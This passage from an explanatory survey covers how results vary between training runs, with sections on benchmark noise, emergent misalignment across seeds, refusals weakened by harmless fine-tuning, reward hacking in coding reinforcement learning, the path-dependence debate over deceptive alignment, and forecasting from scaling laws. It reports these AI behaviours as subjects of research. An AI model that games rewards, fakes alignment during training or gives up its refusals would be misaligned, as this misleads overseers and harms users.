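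For models of up to 32 billion parameters, *Signal and Noise* uses variation between checkpoints of one run as a substitute for repeated runs. It supports this with 20 models of 1 billion parameters, ten with different initializations and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between checkpoints also varied more between runs. Checkpoint variation accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in how much they varied across initializations, and 86% across data orders. This helps identify noisy benchmarks, but checkpoints from one run can't reveal a skill that only another run would have acquired.

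If the Delphi power law continued to hold, the disagreement would fall from 0.016 nats per byte at 9.7 billion parameters to about 0.006 at 1 trillion. This extrapolates to a model about a hundred times the size of the largest Delphi model in the fit, with no repeated runs to check it. Even if the prediction is right, it applies to average disagreement on ordinary text and not to any particular ability.

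## Differences in safety-related behaviour between runs

A safety test usually covers one finished model. If another run of the same recipe would have produced a worse-behaved model, the result applies to the tested model but not to the recipe. Most of the evidence on how safety behaviour differs between runs comes from post-training, which adds much of that behaviour.

### Emergent misalignment

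Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming after they fine-tuned it on code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines the term more strictly. Fine-tuning must have increased the bad behaviour, both the prompts and the harmful content must lie outside the fine-tuning topic, and the change must not simply reflect a loss of ability.

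Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how reliably the effect appears in GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. For each open model and each of two seeds, they fine-tuned one copy on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentence openings (such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would") three times. Another language model scored the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned). The size of the effect is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's. The secure copy serves as the baseline because almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour a little.

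GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models showed it with both seeds. The table lists the effect size for every open model with at least one statistically significant result (marked with an asterisk).

| Model | Parameters | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | +3.06* | +4.42* | both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | +1.02* | +1.21* | both seeds |
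| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | +0.99 | +2.06* | one seed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | +1.34 | +2.29* | one seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | +0.34 | +1.00* | one seed |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | +0.33 | −0.37* | neither seed |

Five other models showed no significant effect with either seed, and the remaining one has a result for only one seed.

The labels in the last column exaggerate the differences between some seeds. Llama-3.1-70B only just missed significance with seed 100 (p = 0.051). For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the published p-values imply a standard error of about 1 point for each seed, so the 0.95-point gap between seeds could easily be chance. The seeds disagree most clearly for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which counts as unaffected. Its two results differ by about 2.8 standard errors, and with seed 200 the copy trained on insecure code behaved better. But this is the most extreme of 11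 such comparisons, so it may also be partly due to chance.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved about eight checkpoints per run and looked for the last one at which the insecure copy was not significantly worse than the secure one. In the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the model had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding task by that checkpoint. They conclude that the misalignment comes from training for too long, and that stopping early usually prevents it.

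But the right moment to stop training depended on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. A developer who found step 24 safe in the first run and stopped at the same step in the second would have had a significantly misaligned model.

The seed mattered even more for truthfulness, which Schreiber and Goldstein measured with TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common false beliefs. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had learned the whole coding task by step 20 and was still as truthful as its secure copy. With the other, the last checkpoint as truthful as the secure copy was at step 3, when the model had learned only 6% of the task. Llama-3.1-70B's two runs differed in a similar way. For both models, early stopping would have worked in one run and failed in the other.

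The outcome depended less on chance with other training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned. Many of their test prompts concern harm and human safety, so the medical advice resembles the test much more than insecure code does.

### Different schedules, similar outcomes

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for training runs that would avoid the effect and found none. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. Some schedules raised the learning rate again at intervals, which might move a model from one low region of the loss surface to another. They then compared pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better behaviour than the other. The largest gap in behaviour among these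 pairs shrank as they sampled more answers, which suggests it was mostly noise. In most of their experiments with various models and data sets, misalignment rose as training loss fell, so how well a model had learned the bad advice seemed to matter more than the schedule.

This conflicts less with Schreiber and Goldstein's results than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues changed the schedule rather than the seed, and they used one of the strongest known triggers of emergent misalignment, so nearly any run might have become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein compared seeds at the same training step rather than at the same loss, so some of the differences they found may arise because some runs had learned the code better than others. Zhang and colleagues add that their runs may all have ended in the same region of the loss surface, or in different regions that all produce misalignment.

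Measurements of emergent misalignment can also depend on superficial features of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 examples of sound advice seemed to reverse the misalignment and prevent the second round of risky advice from bringing it back. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again.

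*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes fine-tuned models that misbehave in different ways despite having the same misalignment rate on a standard set of eight questions. These models come from different fine-tuning conditions, not different seeds, but a comparison of seeds that reports only the rate would also miss such differences.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two collections of ordinary questions and answers, using five seeds for each combination. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests and measured the share each model fulfilled.

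In every case, fine-tuning substantially raised the share of requests the models fulfilled, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. The widest gap was between two Llama models trained for four passes through the same data, which fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests. If five models were equally harmful and chance alone decided which requests each one fulfilled, their scores would typically span 4 or 5 points. The observed gap of 9 points is about twice that, but it is the widest of roughly 40 comparisons, so chance may explain much of it.

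Such variation can reverse the result of a small experiment. The Llama models were more harmful on average when their words were sampled more randomly, but the scores overlapped so much that a researcher with only one fine-tuned model might have found the opposite. The content of the training data had a clearer effect. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions, it became only slightly more harmful.

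These models all started from the same pretrained model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that a model's pretraining run affects which harmful requests it refuses much more than its data recipe does.

### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

The seed had a large effect on one narrow behaviour in *ufakzeka-1* (Teke, 2026), a Turkish chat model with 151 million parameters. Teke tested whether the model could still recall the user's name after a long story without confusing it with a character's name. Three runs on identical data failed 3, 9 and 18 of 50 trials, far more variation than sampling error would normally produce. Three runs of a later recipe failed 46, 30 and 59 of 200 trials. Their scores for general helpfulness ranged from 75.2 to 81.2, almost as widely as those of the last 14 checkpoints from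 all the recipes Teke had tried.

Forgetting a name is more a reliability problem than a safety problem, but Teke also tested refusals. An early version refused only 34 of 64 requests about dangerous substances that were worded differently from the training examples. After Teke added many more phrasings to the training data, the model refused all 64, and the improvement held across seeds. None of the changes to the data stopped the model from forgetting names. Training on varied examples of a behaviour may therefore make it depend less on the seed, if the model is capable of learning it.

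Side effects of post-training can also vary in size between runs. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that training a model to answer in a particular style raised its rate of stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points with three different seeds. The largest increase was more than twice the smallest, and was the only one clearly different from zero.

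Reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness, because the model learns from answers it generates. An early difference between two runs can therefore change the data each one learns from later.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found an effect that changed direction between seeds. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning, to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. They then tested whether the content of the reasoning influenced the decision, since reading it is of little use for oversight if it doesn't. The model had to decide again with only the first half of its reasoning, and then with meaningless filler of the same length as the reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the decision changed in 27.7% of cases with half the reasoning and in 40.3% with filler. The difference of 12.6 percentage points is a measure of how much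 the content matters.

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6 points | −7.0 | +11.0 |
| Correct decisions, plus a bonus for relying on the reasoning | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 |

All six results are statistically significant, including the negative one. The significance tests account for the limited number of conversations but not for the variation between training runs. A researcher comparing only the second runs with each reward would conclude that the bonus helped a great deal, while the third runs suggest that it did slight harm. Mendi and Bent conclude that the two rewards can't be told apart.

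Some reinforcement learning results vary much less between runs. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained coding models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, using three seeds for each of three rewards. Under the looser rewards, a program only had to pass small tests, so a model could earn the reward with a program too slow for larger inputs. This is a mild case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing what its designers intended. The share of problems solved had a standard deviation across seeds of about half a percentage point or less for the larger model, and 0.7 to 1 point for the smaller one.

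The larger model's failures varied more, but the reward affected them much more than the seed did. After training with a loose reward, 17.3% of its programs for hard problems ran out of time or memory, compared with 8.7% after training with the strictest one. The standard deviations between seeds were 1.3 and 0.9 points. The strictest reward also led to more programs that crashed or gave wrong answers, 49.0% compared with 37.5%. The standard deviations for these were 3.3 and 0.7 points.

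*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also found little variation between five fine-tuning runs in how often a model pursued reward for its own sake. The differences were small compared with the effects the paper reports, which were typically 30 to 60 percentage points. However, any two runs shared more than 80% of their training documents, so runs trained on independent samples would probably have varied more.

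Size alone doesn't explain why the larger coding model's solve rate was so steady, because the Greek reasoning model in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* is slightly larger and its scores varied far more. The researchers suggest that using only some of the parameters for each token might amplify differences between seeds, but they did not test this.

### The debate over path dependence

Some AI safety researchers are interested in the broader question of whether repeating a model's training would produce a model with the same motives, or whether those motives depend on chance. They discuss this as path dependence, which the AI Alignment Forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training.

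The question is especially important for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only as a means to some other goal. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger explains that such a model would behave exactly like a truly aligned one throughout training. Researchers couldn't tell the two apart by their loss or test scores, so they would have to work out whether training is more likely to produce a deceptive model or an aligned one.

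If path dependence is high, small differences early in training can lead to very different models. For example, a feature that a network learns early may work well enough that the network never learns an alternative. Hubinger cites as evidence McCoy, Min and Linzen's copies of BERT and reinforcement learning experiments in which the same setup sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

If path dependence is low, similar training runs end at essentially the same simple solution, whatever happens during training. Hubinger's main example is grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic performs poorly on new problems for a long time and then learns the exact method. He also cites research comparing ordinary training with drawing weights at random until some fit the data. Both tend to find the same solutions, which suggests that the route taken by training matters little. Hubinger leaned slightly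 towards low path dependence but considered both views plausible.

According to the post, if path dependence is high, a check or correction in the middle of training is more likely to hold for the finished model, but two companies that follow nearly the same procedure could end up with models that differ in how safe they are. If path dependence is low, their models would be more alike, but late changes in training could undo properties that had seemed settled. Repeating the training also wouldn't help if the usual outcome were bad.

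The answer may also differ between training procedures, as commenters on the post pointed out. In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, Robert Kirk argues that it depends on how thoroughly a model has been pretrained. The fine-tuned copies of BERT fell into groups, while those of RoBERTa did not. Kirk suggests that RoBERTa's longer pretraining made one set of features stand out as the most useful, so every fine-tuning run relied on it. If so, a small model trained on a lot of text could give more consistent results after fine-tuning than a large model trained on less, even if a scaling law predicts the same loss for both. Kirk calls the argument speculative, and BERT and RoBERTa also differ in other ways.

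### What the experiments can say about motives

Experiments on emergent misalignment give mixed evidence about path dependence. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned every model that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, as one would expect if path dependence were low, but with insecure code the outcome sometimes differed between seeds.

They also suggest that path dependence involves more than one property. According to the post, outcomes that vary between runs should go together with early checks that remain valid, though the post acknowledges that it has not shown this. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the outcome sometimes varied with the seed, but a model that passed the test early in fine-tuning could still fail it 20 or 30 steps later. These were short runs on deliberately bad data, so longer, more ordinary training may give different results.

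None of these studies measures motives directly. Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, and a model can start to misbehave more or less often without its goals having changed. The question-formation experiments come closer to measuring motives, because their test sentences showed which of two grammatical rules a run had learned. Different runs learned different rules, so it is plausible that chance could also determine which motives a model learns in training. But a preference between two grammatical rules is much simpler than a goal, and no equally clear test exists for goals.

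Most of the safety experiments start from a single pretrained model, so they can't detect any differences in motives that arise during pretraining. Experiments with only a few seeds would probably miss a rare outcome, and even if one run did produce a deceptively aligned model, it might pass the same tests as the others.

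## Forecasting one model from scaling fits

Developers of the most capable language models usually train their largest model only once. Before they start, they use the results of smaller models to estimate what it will be able to do. These forecasts are often accurate for the loss and for averages over many benchmarks, but they can be much less accurate for a single ability. Some of that error would remain even if the fitted curve were exactly right.

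### From compute to loss to score

A scaling law predicts loss, but developers also want to know how well a model will do on particular tasks, so many forecast in two steps. *Signal and Noise* uses this method to predict the scores of OLMo 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters.

The first step fits a curve from compute to loss. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training, roughly 6ND for a transformer with N parameters and D training tokens. The loss can be the pretraining loss or, as in *Signal and Noise*, the loss on a benchmark's correct answers. The second step fits a curve from that loss to the benchmark score. A common choice is the logistic curve:

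score = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score a model gets by guessing and a is the most it can gain above that. L₀ is the loss at which a model has achieved half of that gain. The steepness k is negative because the score rises as the loss falls.

Suppose b is 25%, a is 70 points, L₀ is 2.4 nats and k is −4. A model with a loss of 2.6 should score 47%, one with a loss of 2.4 should score 60%, and one with a loss of 2.2 should score 73%. Near the middle of the curve, a 0.01-nat drop in loss raises the predicted score by 0.7 points.

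A single model can depart from the forecast at either step. If the two departures are independent, their variances add:

variance of score ≈ slope² × variance of loss + variance of score at a given loss

The losses in Sengupta's runs of one recipe had a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats, which corresponds to only 0.25 points on this curve. If scores at the same loss also have a standard deviation of 1 point, the total is √(0.25² + 1²), or 1.03 points. Nearly all of the scatter then comes from the second step, so a perfect forecast of the loss would hardly reduce it. Allen-Zhu's retrieval scores, which varied widely between runs with similar perplexity, are consistent with this.

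### Uncertainty about the curve and scatter around it

Two kinds of uncertainty affect a forecast for one model. The fitted curve may be in the wrong place, because it comes from a limited number of small models. The new model may also land above or below the curve, as the small models did. For a straight line fitted to n small models, the standard prediction interval includes both:

ŷ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

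Here ŷ is the forecast and s is the standard deviation of the models' scores around the line. The horizontal axis might be the logarithm of compute. The small models' positions on it are xᵢ, with average x̄, and the new model's position is x₀. For a 95% interval, t is about 2 when n is large. The 1 under the square root accounts for the new model's own scatter, and the other two terms account for uncertainty about the line. The last term grows as x₀ moves away from the small models, so extrapolating further makes the forecast less certain.

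In the table's example, s is 4 points. The developer trains small models at four sizes, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and forecasts a model with ten times the compute of the largest.

| Runs at each size | Small models in total | Standard error of the line | Scatter of one model | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.9 points | 4 points | ±27 points |
| 5 | 20 | 2.2 | 4 | ±9.6 |
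| 25 | 100 | 1.0 | 4 | ±8.2 |
| 250 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 4 | ±7.9 |

The first few repeats improve the forecast a lot. After that, the standard error of the line keeps falling towards zero, but the prediction interval stays near ±8 points. Training more small models helps estimate the average score of large models and the spread among small ones, but it gives no information about whether the one large model will score above or below its expected average.

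With only one run at each size, a developer can't tell how much of the scatter comes from chance. A point may lie off the line because that run was unusual or because the true relationship is curved. Repeated runs at the same size distinguish between these explanations.

Published intervals sometimes leave out uncertainty from both training seeds and curve fitting. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) forecasts the accuracy of image models and gives 95% intervals for the average forecast error. The researchers calculated these intervals by redrawing the set of test configurations 10,000 times without refitting the curves, and they note that the intervals exclude both sources of uncertainty.

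The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line, the scatter is the same for models of every size, and the scatter is roughly normal. A developer can relax the first two assumptions by fitting a different curve or letting the scatter change with size. The third assumption fails badly when runs split into two groups.

### Two forecasts of 50%

Suppose a scaling fit predicts a score of 50% on each of two tasks, and 50% is the true average over all possible runs. On task A, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. On task B, half the runs score 5% and half score 95%.

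| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over runs | 50% | 50% |
| Standard deviation over runs | 1 point | 45 points |
| Average distance of a run from the forecast | 0.8 points | 45 points |
| Standard error of the average from 100 runs | 0.1 points | 4.5 points |
| Chance that a run scores above 80% | practically zero | 50% |

The forecast for task A is useful because about 95% of runs will score between 48% and 52%. On task B, no run scores near the forecast. Even if a developer used 10,000 runs to measure the average to within about half a point, the next run's score would still differ from that average by 45 points.

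An ordinary prediction interval doesn't solve the problem. For task B, it would run from −38% to 138%, a range that includes impossible scores and also scores near 50%, which never occur. Forecasting a different single number doesn't help much either. A forecast of 95% is exactly right half the time and wrong by 90 points the other half, so its average error is also 45 points.

The difference matters most when a decision depends on a threshold. If a developer plans extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80% on a dangerous task, the forecast of 50% suggests that the model won't need them. This is correct for task A, but for task B there is an even chance that the model will.

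Task B is an extreme case, but Zhao and colleagues' addition models came fairly close to it at some sizes. Madaan and colleagues' ordinary benchmark averages look much more like task A.

### How well published forecasts do

A forecast also depends on the task's scores following the kind of curve being fitted. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, took 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and plotted each task's scores against the models' loss. On 18 tasks (39%), the scores fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. On the other 28, scores got worse with lower loss, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear trend, or showed no trend.

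Small changes in the experiment could change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, scores rose and fell in the earlier study but followed a clean trend in a second project, which gave its models more answer options. On BoolQ, the second project's models, whose losses covered only a narrow range, seemed to show no trend, but the earlier study's wider range revealed one. The text used to measure loss also mattered. Models trained on two different collections followed the same curve on HellaSwag when loss was measured on ordinary web text, but one collection seemed much better than the other when it was measured on computer code.

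The low share of straight lines (39%) mainly reflects the shape of the curves. It is compatible with Lourie and Cho's later claim that equal loss means equal capabilities when the training data stay the same, because a score can depend closely on loss without following a curve that is easy to extrapolate. Lourie and colleagues compared models with different sizes and training data and did not repeat runs with new seeds, so they can't tell how many of the irregular trends come from chance. If runs fall into two groups on an ability, a plot with one model at each size could look like a sudden jump or like noise.

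*Signal and Noise* shows how much forecast errors differ between benchmarks. The table gives relative errors in predicting OLMo 2 13B's performance from models with at most 1 billion parameters. If the 13B model scored 50%, an error of 10% would mean 5 points. The last column gives the error in predicting the model's loss per byte on correct answers.

| Benchmark | Error in predicted score | Error in predicted loss |
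|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| SQuAD | 7.6% | 27.8% |
| HumanEval | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| GSM8K | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| Average of 30 benchmarks | 2.3% | 0.4% |

The forecast for the overall average was much better than most of the single-benchmark forecasts in the table. Loss was easier to predict than the usual score on 73% of the benchmarks, with SQuAD a clear exception. But each figure describes one forecast of one finished model, so a very small error may be partly luck, and another run of the 13-billion-parameter model could have produced different errors.

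The researchers also measured how much the model's score on each benchmark fluctuated over its last 30 checkpoints. Benchmarks with larger fluctuations tended to have larger forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.65 over the 30 benchmarks. They suggest that the fluctuation limits how accurate a forecast can be, except by chance. Some small models fluctuate in the same way, and averaging their last few checkpoints before fitting the curve improved the forecasts of loss on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. On GSM8K, the error fell from 7.5% to 3.9%. Averaging makes the curve more accurate but doesn't reduce the target model's own fluctuation.

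The true floor can be higher than checkpoint noise suggests. On task B, every run might stay at either 5% or 95% near the end of training. Checkpoint noise would then be close to zero, but even the best single forecast would miss by 45 points on average. The 20 smaller runs described earlier showed that checkpoint noise is a good way to rank benchmarks but need not equal the spread between runs.

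### Models that estimate their own uncertainty

In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) directly separated scatter from uncertainty about the fit. They collected scores on 12 benchmarks for 285 released models from 170 families. Their statistical model gives each language model four hidden skills, which correspond roughly to mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning. A language model's level in each skill depends on its family, size and amount of training text, and scores on each benchmark depend on some mixture of the skills.

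The method gives an expected score μ for each language model and benchmark. Actual scores scatter around it with a variance of

μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ)

where φ is a constant fitted to each benchmark. If μ is 50% and φ is 99, for example, the standard deviation is 5 points.

Cai and colleagues left several models out of the fit, including Qwen-2-72B and Llama-3-70B, and calculated 95% prediction intervals for their scores. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual scores. To find out what made the intervals wide, they fixed every fitted quantity at its average value, so that only the scatter remained. The intervals kept most of their width, so more data of the same kind would have narrowed them only slightly.

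This matches the example with 1,000 small models, but the released models differ in training data, methods and post-training, and each is a single run. Cai and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the scatter would remain if a developer repeated one recipe with a new seed. Their formula also poorly describes scores that fall into two groups. At an expected score of 50%, it produces a single hump whenever the standard deviation is below about 29 points, and it uses the same φ for all models on a benchmark. In a later variant, they let φ change with model size and training text, which narrowed some intervals and widened others.

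A more flexible method can reduce the average error. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast how a language model's scores will develop. They trained it on 144 pretraining runs with scores on 66 tasks. Its inputs are the scores from the first 20% of a run and the probabilities the language model gives to about 256,000 tokens of ordinary text.

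Its average error was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for logistic curves, even though Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves the true future loss. It correctly predicted which of two training configurations would end with the better score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves. About 90% of the reduction in error came from using the early scores and a more flexible method, and the rest came from the token probabilities. Replacing the token probabilities with an average brought no benefit, which supports the idea that an average loss hides useful information.

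The error still depended heavily on the task. It was 0.5 points on HellaSwag and 5.3 on BoolQ, where the logistic curves had an error of 6.5. BoolQ scores also fluctuate a lot between checkpoints, and they varied by up to 3 points between Allen-Zhu's runs. Some of the BoolQ error may therefore be impossible for any forecasting method to remove.

Unlike a forecast made before training, the network's forecast uses data from the beginning of the run it predicts. If a run is unusual from the start, its early scores may show this. For a very large model, however, the developer has to pay for a fifth of the training first. The early scores may also give no sign of an ability that appears suddenly after that point.

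Of the studies discussed here, none measures how much repeated runs of the target model would differ:

| Study | Source of the scatter or error | What it shows about seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues | models with different sizes and training data | nothing directly |
| *Signal and Noise* | checkpoints of one 13-billion-parameter run | indirect evidence from 20 runs of a smaller model |
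| Cai and colleagues | released models from many families | nothing directly |
| Hu and colleagues | runs with new seeds, data or architectures | forecasts work on new seeds, but the spread between seeds is not reported |

### How many runs a comparison needs

Developers also use small models to choose between recipes. This is an easier problem than forecasting one model, because it concerns the average result of each recipe, and repeated runs do make an average more certain. The number of runs can still be large. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the standard formula for the number of runs of each recipe:

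n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² × 2σ²/Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference the developer wants to detect. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84. Verma's own reinforcement learning runs had a standard deviation of about 5 points, which gives the following numbers:

| Difference to detect | Runs of each recipe | Runs in total |
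|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 32 |
| 3 points | 44 | 88 |
| 2 points | 99 | 198 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed, while reducing the spread between runs lowers it. Verma found that a version of a model with 4-bit weights varied about a third as much between runs, which cut the number needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7.

The standard deviation has to come from independent runs. Verma warns against substituting the fluctuation between checkpoints or the sampling error of the test.

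Verma's 5 points come from small-scale reinforcement learning, and pretraining scores can vary much less. Madaan and colleagues found a spread of 1.11 points on HumanEval, so detecting a 1-point difference there would take 20 runs of each recipe. On HellaSwag, the spread was 0.21 points, and one run of each would be enough if the developer already knew the spread. On task B, detecting a rise in the share of successful runs from 50% to 60% would take nearly 400 runs of each recipe.

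That many runs are not feasible for the largest models. Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If a developer scales the training text in proportion to model size, a model with a hundredth of the parameters needs only a ten-thousandth of the compute. A hundred runs at the smaller size therefore use 1% of the compute of one large run, while repeating the large run once doubles the compute. With enough compute for 32 large runs, a developer could instead train one model with almost six times as many parameters on almost six times as much text. *Signal and Noise* notes that training even several large models is too expensive in most development settings.

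### Forecasting a distribution

If runs can differ widely, a developer can forecast the likely results and the probability of each. For task B, a good forecast would give equal odds to results of about 5% and about 95%. The developer still wouldn't know which to expect, but could prepare for both.

One way to make such forecasts is to predict quantiles, which are scores that a given share of models will fall below. Hu and colleagues' network predicts five of them, from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. They trained it with a penalty that depends on the direction of the error. For a quantile τ, a forecast q and an actual score y, the penalty is

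τ × (y − q) if y is at least q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) otherwise

For the 90% quantile, the penalty is 9 when the score is 10 points above the forecast and 1 when it is 10 points below. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the forecast is the level that scores exceed one time in ten.

On new runs, 77.6% of the actual scores fell between the predicted 10% and 90% quantiles, close to the intended 80%. This is an average over many tasks, so the intervals could still be too narrow for the few tasks on which runs split. Even a correct interval can fail to show a split. On task B, the interval would span scores from 5% to 95% and contain every run. The 25% and 75% quantiles would be more informative, because they would also be at scores of 5% and 95%.

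Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 models to estimate the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute would not exceed. At 10²⁴ operations, this limit was 54% on a set of difficult mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. They also fitted a curve of the limit against compute to older models and checked it on newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, the limit kept rising over time.

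These models come from many developers, and most of the spread between them probably reflects different recipes and post-training, so it can't be used to estimate the spread between seeds. The same approach could still work for repeated runs of one recipe. A developer could train many small models at several sizes, record the share of runs at each size that acquire an ability, and extrapolate that share to the large model. With 200 runs at one size, the standard error of a 50% share is 3.5 percentage points.

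The method fails for abilities that small models almost never acquire. In the earlier invented example, the hardest skill appears in 0.1% of runs at 1 billion parameters and 50% of runs at 1 trillion. A developer who trained 200 models with 1 billion parameters would have an 82% chance of seeing no successes, and in that case would have no basis for predicting the 50% rate at 1 trillion.

A forecast of this kind is also hard to check, because a finished model either has the ability or lacks it, and both outcomes are consistent with a 50% forecast. Developers would have to collect forecasts for many abilities and see whether about half of those given a 50% chance appeared. This check is imperfect when the abilities depend on one another.

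### Testing the finished model

Once training is over, developers can test the weights they have instead of relying on forecasts. This is a strong reply to worries about the spread between runs. On task B, testing even thousands of small models can't show which group the large model will join, but a 20-question test of the trained large model almost certainly can. A model in the lower group would get about one question right, and a model in the upper group about 19. The only remaining uncertainty is the test's ordinary sampling error.

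Testing the finished model comes too late for some decisions, such as whether to pay for training or how much security to prepare. Developers can test checkpoints during training to get an earlier warning, though the model's abilities may still change afterward.

More importantly, testing helps only with the behaviours that the developer tests. McCoy, Min and Linzen's copies of BERT scored similarly on MNLI, and repeating that test would not have revealed how much they differed. The differences appeared when the copies were tested on HANS, which researchers built because they already suspected that models were using shortcuts.

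Even the right kind of test can miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 randomly chosen prompts has a 90% chance of finding nothing. A developer who had seen another run of the recipe misbehave would know where to look, but developers who train only one large model have no other run to compare.

### Predicting behaviour from a model's internals

A developer might find some untested weaknesses by looking inside the model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that existing tests miss some failures because they don't cover every condition a model may meet, and that internal signals could help researchers design harder tests for a particular model. This is a proposal for research, and the best evidence that it could work comes from small models.

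One example is the probe that Yang and Park used to pick out some of the runs that would generalize well. Li and colleagues went further and used a bracket model's attention on ordinary strings to predict how it would treat unusual ones. They repeated the analysis with 79 models that turn statements into questions. In some, an attention head focused on the main verb's auxiliary, the word the correct rule moves to the front, just before the question began. Models with such a head usually applied the correct rule to unfamiliar sentences, even though all 79 did equally well on familiar ones.

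The head didn't seem to produce the behaviour it predicted. When Li and colleagues removed its attention pattern, the models treated unfamiliar sentences much as before. In the bracket models, the most common kind of head associated with the nesting rule interfered with applying it. When the researchers made every head spread its attention evenly over the earlier symbols, models with this kind of head got better at rejecting badly nested strings. Models with a rarer kind of head got worse, as one would expect if that head helped to apply the rule.

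In the same experiment, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average. A researcher who tested only those strings would have concluded that the heads hardly mattered. This is also a reason to be cautious about explanations of a model's behaviour that researchers have checked only on familiar inputs.

A reliable correlation may be enough for forecasting, whatever its cause. But Li and colleagues could find the correlation only because they had many models and knew which rule each one followed. They expect the method to be harder to use on large models, where a single attention head usually matters less and researchers don't know in advance which rules the model might have learned. A developer with one large model would have to look for correlations in smaller models, and nobody has yet shown that correlations found there also hold for larger ones.
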